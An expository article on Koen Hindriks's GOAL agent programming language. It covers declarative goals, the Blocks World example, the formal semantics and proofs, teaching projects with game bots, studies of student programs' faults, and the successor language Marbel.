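# Koen Hindriks and the GOAL Agent Programming Language

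## What GOAL is and how a program in it works

GOAL, short for Goal-Oriented Agent Language, is a programming language for software agents. An agent here is a program that receives information from an environment and selects its own actions there. The environment can be a toy puzzle, a computer game or a physical robot. A GOAL programmer writes the facts the agent starts with, the situation it should bring about, and rules that choose an action by comparing the facts with that situation.

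Koen Hindriks, born in 1971, designed GOAL with colleagues at Utrecht University. He had studied computing science in Groningen, and his Utrecht dissertation, *Agent programming languages* (2001), presented GOAL and an older, related language, 3APL. He went on to Delft University of Technology, whose staff page *Koen V. Hindriks* lists him as an associate professor in the Interactive Intelligence section. He is now professor of Social Artificial Intelligence at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. According to the university's page *prof. dr. Koen Hindriks*, he heads its Social AI Lab and studies conversational agents and social robots, including robots that help shoppers decide what to buy.

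### Goals as plans and goals as states

The terms "belief" and "goal" come from the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, in which an agent's decisions follow from what it believes, what it wants and what it has committed to. Koeman (2019), in *Tools for Developing Cognitive Agents*, traces the model to the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on intention in the 1980s. Both terms have a narrow meaning when applied to a program. Saying that a GOAL agent believes a statement means only that the statement follows from the facts in its database.

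Some early agent researchers tried to make this vocabulary precise with modal logics, formal systems that add operators such as "the agent believes that" and "the agent has the goal that" to ordinary logic. Others built programming languages, but the two efforts were never properly connected. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* (2002), by de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues, attributes this gap to how the word "goal" was used.

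In the logics, a goal is declarative, a "goal-to-be". Its content is a sentence describing a state of the world, such as "block a is on block e". Because that sentence is true or false in any given situation, a logician can ask whether the agent believes it and write laws relating goals to beliefs, for instance that an agent no longer has a goal to achieve something it believes is already true. In the programming languages, a goal was procedural, a "goal-to-do". It was a structure built out of actions, such as "put a on the table, then put b on the table", which is neither true nor false. Anyone trying to show that a program obeyed the logic therefore found nothing in the program for the goal operator to refer to, so the laws linking goals to beliefs could not be applied.

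These structures were called commitments in AGENT-0 (one of the first agent languages), intentions in AgentSpeak, and goals in 3APL. According to Hindriks's *The Shaping of the Agent-Oriented Mindset* (2014), an AgentSpeak agent has a library of plans that should give it the means to achieve its goals. 3APL added practical reasoning rules, which let an agent monitor and revise its own goals while it runs (Hindriks, De Boer and colleagues, *Agent Programming in 3APL*, 1999). But the goals these rules revise are still procedures, as Hindriks said of his own language in his dissertation.

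A GOAL agent stores its goals as sentences in the same logical language as its beliefs, and its mental state contains no plans. To turn these sentences into behaviour, GOAL's designers borrowed from UNITY, a language for concurrent computing in which a program is a set of actions executing in parallel. The agent repeatedly checks its beliefs and goals and picks an action, rather than following a script.

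The differences between GOAL and other agent languages have since narrowed. Koeman describes 2APL, a later relative of 3APL, in which an agent has both declarative goals and plans. If a plan ends without reaching its goal, the agent keeps the goal and can try a different plan. Jason, an extended version of AgentSpeak, still works mainly by matching events to plans. A basic GOAL agent remains unusual in having no plans.

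### A program for the Blocks World

In *Programming Rational Agents in GOAL*, Hindriks (2009) explains the language with the Blocks World, a puzzle used for decades as a test case in artificial intelligence. Blocks stand in towers on a table with unlimited room. The agent can move one block at a time, onto another block or the table, and only if nothing is on top of it. His example has seven blocks.

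| Block | Rests at the start on | Should rest on | In position at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | e | no |
| b | c | the table | no |
| c | the table | the table | yes |
| d | e | c | no |
| e | the table | b | no |
| f | g | d | no |
| g | the table | the table | yes |

A block counts as in position only if it rests where it should and every block beneath it does too. Otherwise it is misplaced.

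The program has five parts. The first, *knowledge*, holds what never changes: that there are seven blocks, that the table always has room, and two definitions written in Prolog. In this programming language, the programmer states facts and rules, and the computer derives answers from them. A block is `clear` when no other block is on it. A list of blocks is a `tower` when each block rests on the next and the last rests on the table. The top of a tower need not be clear, so `[b,c]` is a tower at the start even though block a is on block b.

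The definition of `clear` works only for an agent that knows where every block is. Prolog treats whatever it cannot prove as false, so an agent with no record of anything on top of a block will conclude that the block is clear, even though there may be a block on it that the agent has not observed.

The *beliefs* are the facts in the second column of the table, in the form `on(a,b)`, and the *goals* section holds those in the third. Commas join the seven facts into a single goal, which the agent achieves only when all seven are true at the same time. Full stops would make them seven separate goals, which it could achieve at different times. An agent with separate goals to have a on b and b on c could put a on b, take it off, put b on c, and count both as done without building the tower. Separate goals can therefore contradict each other. An agent can have the goals `on(a,b)` and `on(b,a)`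 and achieve them in turn, but it cannot believe both at once.

The rules query this store through conditions. `bel(φ)` holds if φ follows from the agent's beliefs together with its knowledge. `goal(φ)` holds if φ follows from one of its goals together with its knowledge. For example, the agent can derive that it has the goal `tower([e,b])`, which nobody wrote down, because its goal has e on b and b on the table, and its knowledge includes the definition of a tower. The most useful condition is `a-goal(φ)`, for "achievement goal", which abbreviates `goal(φ)` together with `not(bel(φ))`. It holds when φ is something the agent wants but does not yet believe to be true. "Block X is misplaced" can then be written as `a-goal(tower([X|T]))`, where `T` stands for the blocks that should be under X.

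The *action specification* describes the only action, `move(X,Y)`. Its precondition requires X and Y to be clear and finds Z, the thing X is currently on. Its postcondition deletes the fact that X is on Z and adds the fact that X is on Y.

That leaves the decision rules, of which there are two:

- The first proposes `move(X,Y)` if `a-goal(tower([X,Y|T]))` and `bel(tower([Y|T]))` both hold. In words: the tower that should be under X already stands, and only X is missing from it. Hindriks calls such a move constructive, because X will never have to move again.
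- The second proposes `move(X,table)` if `a-goal(tower([X|T]))` holds, that is, if X is misplaced.

An action becomes an option when a rule proposes it and its precondition holds. At the start, Hindriks lists nine moves that satisfy the precondition, since a, d and f are clear and each could go to the table or onto either of the others. The rules narrow these to three. The second rule proposes moving all five misplaced blocks to the table, but b and e have blocks on top of them, so only a, d and f can move. The first rule proposes moving d onto c, because c is in position and d belongs there, but b is still on c, so the precondition fails.

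Suppose the agent moves a to the table. GOAL deletes `on(a,b)` from the agent's beliefs, adds `on(a,table)`, and checks whether the agent has achieved its goal. It has not, so GOAL keeps the goal. By default, GOAL drops a goal only when the agent believes all of it has been achieved, a policy known as blind commitment. Block b is now clear, so the agent can move it to the table, where the goal requires it to be. That clears c, and the agent can then move d onto c, f onto d, e onto b and a onto e, solving the puzzle in six moves in total.

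No run can be shorter, because each of the five misplaced blocks has to move at least once and a has to move twice. Block a starts above b and must end above b, but b has to move in between. Hindriks (2022), in *Programming Marbel Agents*, the guide to GOAL's successor language, calls such a block a self-deadlock and reports that on average nearly 40% of blocks are self-deadlocks.

### What the program leaves open

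The agent won't necessarily take the six-move route, because it picks arbitrarily when several actions are possible. Two runs of the same program can therefore differ. GOAL programmers say that such a program underspecifies the choice of action. For example, once c is free, the first rule allows the agent to move d onto c, while the second allows it to move d to the table because d is still misplaced. Whenever the agent can make a constructive move with a block, it can also move that block to the table. Hindriks gives the three possible six-move runs, which differ only in when f goes onto d. He also traces a run in which the agent first puts a, b, d and f on the table and then builds both towers. That run takes eight moves because d and f each go to the table before moving to their final positions.

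The agent needs at most eight moves, provided that it never "moves" a block from the table to the table. The printed program allows this. After the agent's first move, `a` is on the table, clear and still misplaced, so the second rule proposes moving it to the table again. The action would delete `on(a,table)` and then add it back, and an agent choosing arbitrarily could repeat this any number of times. Hindriks saw that a misplaced block might shift about on the table and suggested adding `not(X=Y)` to the precondition. This looks like a mistake. X is the block and Y is its destination, so the condition would stop the agent from putting a block on top of itself, but not from moving `a` from table to table. The condition `not(on(X,Y))` would work, but Hindriks considers it in the same passage and sets it aside as unnecessary. The whole program is 26 lines long, so a reader can find the fault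 by hand.

Finding the shortest solution to a Blocks World problem is NP-hard, meaning that computer scientists know no fast general method for it, so a simple program could not be expected to find it every time. The obvious fallback is to put every block on the table and then build, which takes at most two moves per block. Despite its looseness, the GOAL agent needed somewhat fewer moves on average than this method in Hindriks's comparison, because it sometimes makes a constructive move before every block is on the table.

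Later versions of the language give the programmer more control over rule evaluation, and the GOAL home page lists four modes. Koeman illustrates random order with an agent whose only goal is the fact `finished`. Its two rules are always applicable. One performs an action that has `finished` as its effect, and the other inserts the fact directly. The agent achieves its goal and stops whichever rule it applies, but the code it executes can differ between runs. Trying the rules in the order they are written would only partly help the Blocks World agent. It would move d straight to c once c was free, but at the start all three options come from the second rule, so rule order does not determine whether the agent moves a, d or f first.

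The designers also see the open choices as an opportunity for learning. The programmer writes rules that exclude senseless actions, and a learning mechanism chooses among the rest. In *Learning to Improve Agent Behaviours in GOAL*, Singh and Hindriks (2013) did this with reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its choices according to the rewards they bring. They used the agent's existing mental state as the representation to learn from.

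### Modules, percepts and the choice of logic

GOAL uses modules to structure larger programs, which need more than a flat list of rules. A module groups rules and, where necessary, knowledge, goals and action specifications under a condition called its context. The context determines when the agent may enter the module and which goals it attends to while inside. The agent leaves when none of those goals remain, then returns to its other goals. Hindriks gives the example of a delivery truck that can carry only some of its packages and should first attend to the destinations of the packages on board.

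He also rewrites the Blocks World agent with a module that builds one tower at a time. The agent might start with the tower consisting of g alone, which only requires moving f off g. But the rule about misplaced blocks no longer works, because the module's current goal doesn't specify a position for f. The replacement rule allows the agent to move to the table any block in a tower that isn't part of its current goal. When the goal is g alone, this also permits moving a and d, though neither is on top of g. Hindriks points out this problem and leaves finding a more precise condition as an exercise.

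The Blocks World agent so far only updates its own records. Koeman describes the cycle that an agent connected to an environment goes through. The agent first processes its percepts, which are pieces of symbolic information about what it can currently sense, and updates its beliefs. It then selects an action, and if the precondition holds, GOAL applies the postcondition to the mental state and a new cycle begins. The postcondition records the effect the programmer expected, so if a robot's gripper drops the block, the agent has a false belief until a percept corrects it. Hindriks says he takes for granted whatever computer vision or other processing produces the percepts. Agents can also send one another messages, written in the same language as their beliefs and goals.

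That language does not have to be Prolog. Hindriks's definition of GOAL requires a notation for describing states of affairs, a definition of what follows from what, and a way to update a set of statements with a new one. He names Datalog, a database language, and answer set programming, a form of logic programming, as candidates, and thinks even Bayesian networks, which represent probabilities, might work. The GOAL home page lists support for Prolog and for OWL, a language for describing concepts and their relations on the web, with its query language SPARQL. The 2009 definition requires an agent to use the same technology for its knowledge, beliefs and goals, because otherwise it could not check one against another. Koeman found in 2019 that, in practice, GOAL programmers mostly used SWI-Prolog, the Prolog system on which Hindriks had built the 2009 version.

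## The formal semantics and what can be proved about an agent

A reader can check a 26-line program by hand but can't check every run of it. GOAL therefore has a formal semantics, which defines mathematically how each action changes an agent's beliefs and goals, and a logic for proving, from the program text alone, what must be true of every run. De Boer and colleagues set out both in 2002 for a simplified GOAL without variables, in which sentences combine simple statements such as p and q using "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "not" (¬).

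### Mental states

They define a mental state as a pair ⟨Σ, Γ⟩, where Σ is the set of sentences the agent believes and Γ is the set of its goals. The pair must meet four conditions:

- Σ is consistent.
- Each goal in Γ is consistent.
- Σ does not entail any goal in Γ, so the agent never has a goal that it believes it has achieved.
- Γ contains every consequence of each of its goals, except those the agent already believes.

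Bφ ("the agent believes φ") holds when Σ entails φ, and Gφ ("the agent has the goal φ") holds when φ is in Γ. G therefore corresponds to `a-goal` in the Blocks World program, not to `goal`, which can hold for something the agent already believes.

Each goal must be consistent on its own, but an agent's goals can conflict with each other, so an agent can have both `on(a,b)` and `on(b,a)` as goals. Gp and Gq therefore do not entail G(p ∧ q). If they did, an agent with the goals p and ¬p would also need the goal p ∧ ¬p, which cannot be in Γ because it is a contradiction.

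In the other direction, G(p ∧ q) implies Gp unless the agent already believes p. Hindriks (2010) writes in *A Verification Logic for GOAL Agents* that this exception avoids the side effect problem, in which an agent that wants something must also want all its consequences. But the exception only removes consequences that the agent believes are already true. Hindriks also counts what follows from the agent's background knowledge as a consequence. If an agent knows that anyone who buys a book has spent money, and it hasn't spent any yet, its goal of buying a book gives it the goal of having spent money.

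### How actions change goals

For each ordinary action `a`, the programmer specifies only how it changes the agent's beliefs, using a function T that turns the old beliefs Σ into new ones, T(a, Σ). The semantics determines the effect on goals. Two built-in actions, `adopt` and `drop`, change goals directly.

| Action | Possible when | New beliefs | New goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary action `a` | T(a, Σ) is defined | T(a, Σ) | Γ without the goals that T(a, Σ) entails |
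| `adopt(φ)` | φ is consistent and Σ does not entail it | Σ | Γ plus φ and those consequences of φ that Σ does not entail |
| `drop(φ)` | always | Σ | Γ without the goals that entail φ |

The definition of `adopt` does not require a new goal to be consistent with the old ones, so an agent with the goal p can also adopt ¬p.

The semantics builds in blind commitment, because an ordinary action removes a goal only if the agent now believes it. So if an agent has the goal φ and performs any action other than a drop, it afterwards either believes φ or still has the goal φ (the persistence property). The 2002 rule is too narrow because it makes an exception only for `drop(φ)` itself, but dropping p also removes the goal p ∧ q, which entails p.

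There is also a problem with goals that an agent has partly achieved. Suppose its goal is p ∧ q and it believes p. Then Γ contains p ∧ q and q, but not p. If an action makes the agent stop believing p, De Boer and colleagues write that p becomes a goal again, and they compare this to a maintenance goal, the goal of keeping something true. Their definition of a mental state also requires this, since p follows from p ∧ q and the agent no longer believes it. But in their update function an ordinary action can only remove goals, so Γ still lacks p, and the mental state isn't legal. A decision rule with the condition Gp would not apply, even though the agent needs p again.

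The framework also appeared as a journal article, de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues (2007), *A verification framework for agent programming with declarative goals*. Alexander Birch Jensen, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Denmark, later based a formalisation on that article. Jensen (2021), *Towards Verifying GOAL Agents in Isabelle/HOL*, summarises the framework. In that summary, Γ must still contain the consequences of each goal and Gφ still means that φ is a member of Γ, so the source of the difficulty remains. Jensen's own formalisation avoids it by storing only the goals. A consequence φ counts as a goal if some stored goal entails it and the agent doesn't believe it. Jensen made this change for a different reason. Every goal has infinitely many consequences, so no finite set of goals could satisfy the original definition.

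Hindriks had already used a similar approach in 2010, defining `goal(φ)` by what follows from a stored goal, as in the Blocks World program. This fixes the problem case because the agent stores p ∧ q until it believes both parts, so `a-goal(p)` becomes true again as soon as it stops believing p.

### Giving up a goal

Hindriks wrote in *The Shaping of the Agent-Oriented Mindset* (2014) that agents should not be blindly committed to their goals. By default, a GOAL agent sent to buy a book that has gone out of print will keep that goal forever. The programmer can override this by adding a rule that uses `drop` to remove the goal when the agent believes the book is out of print. GOAL therefore lets programmers avoid blind commitment, but they still have to foresee the reasons for giving up a goal.

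The 2002 and 2010 definitions also differ on what is left when an agent gives up part of a goal. Suppose an agent has the single goal of having bought books T and I, and performs `drop(bought(T))`. Under the 2002 definition, Γ also contains `bought(I)` as a consequence of the larger goal. Since `bought(I)` does not entail `bought(T)`, it remains after the drop, and the agent still wants book I. Under the 2010 definition, the agent has stored only the combined goal, which does entail `bought(T)`, so that goal is removed and the agent no longer wants either book. To keep book I as a goal, the programmer would have to give the agent two separate goals or have it adopt `bought(I)` after the drop.

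### Runs and fairness

De Boer and colleagues call a decision rule a conditional action and write it as φ → do(a), where φ is the condition and `a` is the proposed action. A run is an infinite sequence s₀, b₀, s₁, b₁, …, in which each s is a mental state and each b is the rule scheduled in that state. If the agent cannot apply the scheduled rule, the next mental state is the same as the current one.

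The meaning of a GOAL agent is the set of all fair runs from its initial mental state. A run is fair if every rule is scheduled infinitely often, so the agent cannot forever pass over a rule that stays applicable. Fairness excludes, for example, the run in which the Blocks World agent moves one block from table to table forever.

Whether real runs are fair depends on the interpreter. De Boer and colleagues point out that a correctness proof covers any scheduling of actions that is fair in this sense. An interpreter that always takes the first applicable rule in the program text may be unfair, because it can pass over a later rule indefinitely.

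### Proving that an agent buys two books

Their worked example is a shopping agent with the goal of having bought *The Intentional Stance* by Daniel Dennett (T) and *Intentions, Plans, and Practical Reason* by Michael Bratman (I). It starts on the user's home page and has four rules:

1. On the home page or the cart page, if there is a book it still wants to buy, go to the shop's main page.
2. On the main page, if a book it wants is not in the cart, search for that book.
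3. On the page of a book it wants, put the book in the cart. This opens the cart page.
4. If a book it wants is in the cart, pay. Paying is possible only on the cart page.

The proof starts from axioms about single actions, written as Hoare triples. The triple {φ} a {ψ} means that if φ holds when the agent attempts `a`, then ψ holds afterwards. If `a` is not possible, the attempt changes nothing, so ψ must already hold.

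Some axioms describe what an action changes. For example, if the agent believes it is on the main page and searches for T, it will then believe it is on T's page. Others, called frame axioms, describe what stays the same. For instance, searching does not alter the contents of the cart, and no action reverses a purchase. The programmer writes axioms only about beliefs, and the logic determines what happens to goals, mainly through the persistence property, written as the triple {Gφ} a {Bφ ∨ Gφ}.

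De Boer and colleagues use these axioms to show that once a book the agent wants is in the cart, the book stays there and the agent keeps wanting it until the agent believes it has bought the book. If the agent does anything other than try to pay, the frame axioms imply that the book remains in the cart and the agent does not come to believe it has bought it. By persistence, the agent must then still have the goal. If the agent tries to pay, it comes to believe it has bought the book if it is on the cart page, and otherwise nothing changes.

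The next step is from single actions to whole runs. De Boer and colleagues write "φ ensures ψ" when φ, once true, stays true until ψ becomes true, and ψ does eventually become true. They prove that this follows from two facts about the rules:

- For every rule b, {φ ∧ ¬ψ} b {φ ∨ ψ}. No rule can take the agent out of φ except by making ψ true.
- For at least one rule b, {φ ∧ ¬ψ} b {ψ}. Since a failed attempt changes nothing, this rule must be applicable for as long as φ holds and ψ does not.

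In a fair run, the agent eventually selects the rule that makes ψ true. The proof therefore requires checking each rule instead of each run, which saves much work because the number of runs grows exponentially with the size of the program.

The book-buying proof is a chain of seven such steps. The agent goes from the home page to the main page, to one book's page, to the cart page, back to the main page, to the other book's page, and to the cart page again, and then comes to believe that it has bought both books. De Boer and colleagues conclude that, from the stated starting beliefs, the agent's goal of having bought T and I leads to the belief that it has bought both.

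They work through the first step and leave the rest to the reader. But the seventh step does not hold for the program as printed. When the agent is on the cart page with the second book in the cart, it still has the goal of buying that book, so rule 1 allows it to return to the main page instead of paying. If it does, it can't search, because every book it still has to buy is already in the cart. It can't pay either, because it is no longer on the cart page. No rule takes it back there, so it is stuck, with at least one book unbought. Fairness doesn't rule this out, because from then on no applicable rule is being passed over. An interpreter that tried the rules in the order printed would get stuck every time, without buying anything.

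The fault is easy to repair by letting rule 1 apply only when a book the agent wants is not yet in the cart. The agent can then no longer leave the cart page at the wrong moment, and the argument holds. The method would have exposed the fault, because its seventh step requires a Hoare triple for rule 1, and that triple is false.

With the repair, de Boer and colleagues' result is about what the agent will come to believe. It depends on axioms under which every search finds the book and every payment succeeds. It also assumes that only the agent's own actions change its mental state, so the agent receives no percepts. If the shop declined the payment, an agent that followed these axioms would still conclude that it had bought the books, and the theorem would still be true.

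### Connecting programs to logics of agents

Intention Logic, by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, is one of the best-known modal logics of agents. In *GOAL Agents Instantiate Intention Logic*, Hindriks and van der Hoek (2008) proved that GOAL's verification logic can be embedded in it, so statements about GOAL agents can be translated into Intention Logic. A fragment of Intention Logic can therefore be used to prove properties of GOAL programs. The result does not provide a way to turn an arbitrary Intention Logic specification into a program. Hindriks and van der Hoek also used the result to extend GOAL with temporally extended goals, which concern how things develop over time and not just a state to be reached.

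In the 2010 chapter, Hindriks asked for something stronger, a set of axioms that fits all the runs of a given program and no others. Weaker axioms might not be enough to prove that the agent never does some particular thing. Beliefs were fairly easy to handle, because the agent treats whatever it can't derive as false. Goals were harder, because a list of an agent's goals doesn't rule out its having others, and GOAL programs often contain conditions that hold only when the agent lacks some goal.

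Hindriks solved this with an operator meaning "φ is the agent's only goal". The result therefore covers only agents that have one goal at a time, though that goal can have many parts. The Blocks World agent and the book-buying agent both start with one such goal. But the result would not cover a shopping agent that adopted a second goal when its user asked for another book. The 2010 definition of a run also has no fairness condition, so it includes the run in which a block moves from table to table forever. Proving that the Blocks World agent eventually finishes would therefore require an additional assumption.

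### Proofs checked by computer

Proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof, are designed to catch errors like the gap in the book-buying proof. In *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents*, Jensen (2022) formalised the verification framework in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, from mental states through Hoare triples to statements about whole runs. The formalisation is about 2,400 lines long and includes a proof that the rules for deriving Hoare triples are sound, meaning that any triple they yield is true. Its persistence rule excludes every drop action, which corrects the overly narrow exception made in 2002.

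Jensen also requires the user to prove that the axioms about an agent's actions are compatible, by showing that some belief update function T satisfies all of them. Without this check, the user could accidentally write contradictory axioms and then prove anything from them.

Jensen's example agent has to collect a block. It goes to a room, moves up to a block, picks it up, returns to the drop zone and puts it down. Jensen proves in Isabelle that the agent reaches a state in which it believes it has collected the block. This took about 1,100 lines, although the agent has only five actions and only one of them makes sense in any given state. It therefore cannot choose a wrong action, as the book-buying agent can. Jensen notes that a proof for a program with several paths to the goal would have to consider all of them.

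The framework handles only single agents and, like the 2002 version, has no variables. Jensen found the proofs tedious to do by hand and Isabelle's built-in automation poorly suited to them. He describes model checking as the current state of the art for exhaustive verification of agents. In model checking, software checks that all possible executions of a system satisfy a property. A model-checking system for agent languages already covers GOAL.

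Jensen simplified the block-collecting agent from real GOAL code. In earlier work he had outlined a mechanical translation from GOAL code into the logic, but he did not formalise it in Isabelle. Isabelle therefore checks that the theorem follows from the specification, but a person still has to check that the specification matches the program.

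## Use in teaching and in multi-agent test environments

The book-buying proof assumed that only the agent's own actions change what it believes. In a game or a simulator, other players also act, and actions take time and sometimes fail. Most of what is known about GOAL in practice comes from such environments, and most of the programmers were students at Delft.

### Connecting an agent to a body

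A GOAL agent can control an elevator in a simulator, a robot, or a character in a game (a "bot"). Behrens, Hindriks and Dix (2010) call these controllable entities in *Towards an environment interface standard for agent platforms*. Hindriks suggests thinking of the entity as the agent's body and the agent as its mind. The GOAL program contains no code for steering a robot or a game character. The Environment Interface Standard (EIS) is the layer of Java software between agents and entities, and it records which agent controls which entity.

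When a rule selects an action, GOAL sends the command through EIS to the entity. Percepts come back through EIS as short logical facts, such as `weapon(redeemer,1)`, which means the bot's Redeemer (a weapon) has one shot left. An agent can request percepts with a sensing action, collect all of them at a fixed point in its cycle, or receive each one when the environment sends it.

GOAL's designers built it to collect all percepts at once, and receiving them one by one caused difficulties. If `on(a,b)` arrives and then `on(a,c)`, an agent that stores both will believe that block a is in two places.

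Before the Environment Interface Standard (EIS), several research groups had connected their agent software to the same game, Unreal Tournament 2004, and had reused little of each other's work. With EIS, programmers write one connection for each environment and one for each agent language. Behrens and colleagues connected GOAL, 2APL, Jason and Jadex (a Java-based agent system), and each took less than a day of coding. The team also connected the Multi-Agent Programming Contest, an annual competition in which teams of agents then herded cows with virtual cowboys. They hoped a shared interface would allow direct comparison of agent languages, but they evaluated only how easy the connections were to make.

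### Capture the flag

Unreal Tournament 2004 is a fast shooting game in which players see only part of what is going on. In *Unreal Goal Bots*, Hindriks, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2011) had the agent control a bot through actions such as `goto`, `pursue` and `setWeapon`, and left the steering to a lower layer of software. An agent that had to choose every turn and step would need to react faster than its logical reasoning allows, while an action as broad as "win the game" would leave students nothing to program. The agent receives a map once, at the start, and then gets percepts about what the bot can see and about the bot's own health, weapons and movement.

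A `goto` can take several seconds, and an enemy may kill the bot on the way, so a programmer can't write a postcondition that reliably describes the result. GOAL therefore sends the command and continues its cycle. The agent learns from percepts whether the bot is moving, is stuck, or has reached its destination, and it can interrupt the trip by choosing another `goto`.

This makes percept rules more important, and these rules, which specify how percepts change the agent's beliefs, are easy to get wrong. The example program in *Unreal Goal Bots*, for a bot that collects special items, stores the bot's movement state in a single fact and allows a `goto` only when that state is `reached`. Performing the `goto` deletes the fact, but the percept rule that should store the new state applies only if there is an old state to replace. As printed, the program therefore lets the bot make at most one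 trip. A second percept rule, for the case in which no old state exists, would fix this.

The game became the basis of a project for first-year computer science students at Delft, who had first taken a course in Prolog and GOAL. Groups of five had about two months to program a team of bots for capture the flag, in which each side tries to steal the other's flag. Each student was expected to work on the project for a day to a day and a half per week. The students had to work out how the bots would move around, collect weapons, fight, communicate and divide up the work. The project ended with a tournament, but the grade depended on a report and a presentation.

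Sixty-five students took part in the project, which Hindriks and colleagues regard as a success. It shows that beginners can learn enough GOAL in one course to build a team of agents for a demanding game. The teams played only each other, so the project gives little evidence of how good they were. Hindriks and colleagues describe the bots developed so far as relatively simple and leave open whether such agents could compete with experienced human players. Speed also limited the number of agents. A laptop could run the game with fewer than ten, but controlling tens of bots was not feasible at the time.

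### How people use the language

The project also produced a collection of programs to study. *An empirical study of agent programs* (Van Riemsdijk and Hindriks, 2009) had already examined GOAL programs for a dynamic Blocks World, which changes while the agent is working, but it covered only three programs, two by researchers and one by a programmer. *An empirical study of patterns in agent programs* (Hindriks, Van Riemsdijk and Jonker, 2012) then analysed 12 Unreal Tournament programs, each by a team of first-year students. With 65 students in groups of five, that would be nearly every team. *An empirical study of cognitive agent programs* (Van Riemsdijk, Hindriks and Jonker, 2012) brought the two case studies together.

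These studies examined the program text to find recurring patterns and see what programmers used each part of the language for, but did not test whether the programs worked. One recurring pattern was the single-instance goal, where an agent should have at most one goal of a certain kind at a time, such as one place to go. GOAL doesn't enforce this, so the programmer has to write a rule that checks for an existing goal before the agent adopts another.

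### Faults in Blocks World for Teams

Michael Winikoff, a computer scientist at the University of Otago, ran such tests on programs for a different environment, Blocks World for Teams. In it, simulated robots search rooms for coloured blocks and deliver them to a drop zone in a given order, for example a red block and then a blue one. With several robots, the task tests coordination, since two robots waste a trip if both fetch the next red block. *Novice Programmers' Faults & Failures in GOAL Programs* (Winikoff, 2014) studied an assignment with only one robot, so its results don't cover coordination. The robot still had to explore, remember what it had seen, and pick up useful blocks it came across.

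Winikoff obtained 55 programs by first-year Delft students, who had started from a partly written program. Four did not run. He ran the other 51 through more than 7,300 test cases and counted a program as correct only if it delivered the required blocks every time, however inefficiently. Ten passed. He then repaired the other 41 with as few changes as he could, set aside five that needed more than ten changes, and classified the faults in the remaining 36.

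| Fault | Programs with it (of 36) |
|---|---|
| Rules in the wrong order | 19 |
| Rule condition too weak | 15 |
| More than one environment action in a rule | 9 |
| Action missing from a rule | 8 |
| Rule condition too strong | 7 |
| Wrong action specification | 6 |
| Typing error | 2 |

In one program, the robot delivered block 44, went back to the room where it had found the block, and kept trying to go to block 44 again indefinitely. The rule for adopting a goal to reach a block checked the block's colour and recorded position, but not whether the robot had already delivered it. The program kept a list of delivered blocks, so Winikoff needed to add only one condition to the rule.

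GOAL is prone to such loops. In Jason, a plan responds to an event, such as the arrival of a new goal, and does not start again unless the event recurs. A GOAL rule can apply in every cycle while its condition holds, so the agent may repeat an action indefinitely if the action changes nothing. The Blocks World agent that moves a block from table to table has the same problem.

Rule order matters because GOAL by then tried rules from top to bottom by default and applied the first one it could. Of the 36 programs, 31 had a fault in a condition or in the order of the rules. Winikoff therefore advises programmers to write conditions so that only one rule applies in any situation. This advice conflicts with the designers' view of underspecified programs as an opportunity for learning, at least for beginners who have no learning mechanism to choose between applicable rules.

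Nine of the programs had more than one environment action in a rule. The language definition forbids this, but the software accepted it and attempted both actions in the same cycle. The students were apparently trying to write short plans, which GOAL leaves out, and expected the agent to finish the first action before starting the second.

Ten of the 51 programs that ran were correct. That figure may understate how well the students did, because a program that failed a single test counted as faulty, and three quarters of the 36 needed six changes or fewer. There is no comparable figure for students who wrote the same robot in another language.

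### StarCraft

StarCraft: Brood War is a real-time strategy game in which players build an economy and an army while fighting each other. Koeman chose it because agents have to respond quickly, coordinate at several levels, and pursue long-term goals with very incomplete information. He designed a connector that gives agents full access to the game. As with Unreal Tournament, the actions had to be abstract enough for rules about beliefs and goals, but detailed enough to allow different strategies.

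Koeman reports that several large-scale uses of the connector produced a varied set of competitive AI systems. This is better evidence that people can write GOAL agents for a complex real-time game than the Delft capture-the-flag tournament is. But an agent's performance depends on the connector's design as well as on the language, so a good result can't be credited to explicit beliefs and goals alone.

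### Marbel, a successor without goals

Hindriks's 2022 guide describes Marbel, a successor to GOAL. Koeman did much of the development. Marbel keeps GOAL's if-then rules, modules and connection to environments through EIS. It merges knowledge and beliefs into one database and drops declarative goals, action specifications and percept rules. Hindriks says the purpose of these changes was to simplify the language.

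One of his first examples is an agent that should print "Hello, world!" ten times. In GOAL, the programmer could give the agent the goal `printedText(10)`, which GOAL would drop once the agent believed it had been achieved. In Marbel, the programmer passes 10 to a module as the parameter `Lines` and has to write a rule that compares the number of printed lines with it. The rule prints the text if `printedText(Count), Count < Lines` holds, meaning that the agent has printed fewer than ten lines. At ten lines the rule no longer applies, and the module ends.

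Some of the features that Marbel drops had caused problems before. Of Winikoff's 36 programs, 17 had failures in handling percepts, and he suggested a shorthand for storing a percept directly as a belief. Marbel has a similar shorthand. The line `replace printedText/1` makes the system replace the old value whenever a new one arrives, which would have prevented the fault in the Unreal Tournament example. Action specifications had also lost much of their use. In Blocks World for Teams, the correct postcondition of an action was `true`, because its effects arrived later as percepts.

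The loss of declarative goals is more serious. A Marbel programmer can store a target in the database, but Marbel treats it like any other fact. It doesn't remove the target when the agent achieves it, and it has no built-in condition like `a-goal`. This reopens the gap between logic and program that GOAL's designers set out to close, so GOAL's verification logic can't be applied to Marbel as it stands. Marbel also loses action specifications, which a planner described on the GOAL home page uses to construct plans.

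Hindriks offers teaching materials for Marbel, with assignments ranging from the Blocks World to StarCraft. Marbel and GOAL share a home page, which still lists GOAL materials for bachelor's and master's courses. It is unclear from these materials which language current courses use.

### Few users outside the classroom

Languages like GOAL have not spread far beyond universities. Koeman wrote in 2019 that applications of multi-agent systems were still not widespread and mostly used older platforms that do not program agents in terms of beliefs and goals. In *The Shaping of the Agent-Oriented Mindset*, Hindriks suggested that uptake may have been slow because researchers had concentrated on conceptual questions, such as how agent programs relate to formal theories of rationality.

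Dix, Hindriks and colleagues (2012) wrote in *Engineering Multiagent Systems*, a report on a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, that with so many systems available, the distinctive benefits of each were no longer clear. One participant, Rem Collier of University College Dublin, pointed to a lack of significant work comparing agent-based solutions with others. Jeremy Baxter of the defence company QinetiQ, who had used agents to control unmanned aircraft, said that the effort of learning new tools and languages was hard to justify in a project. He thought libraries of components might win more acceptance than complete new languages.

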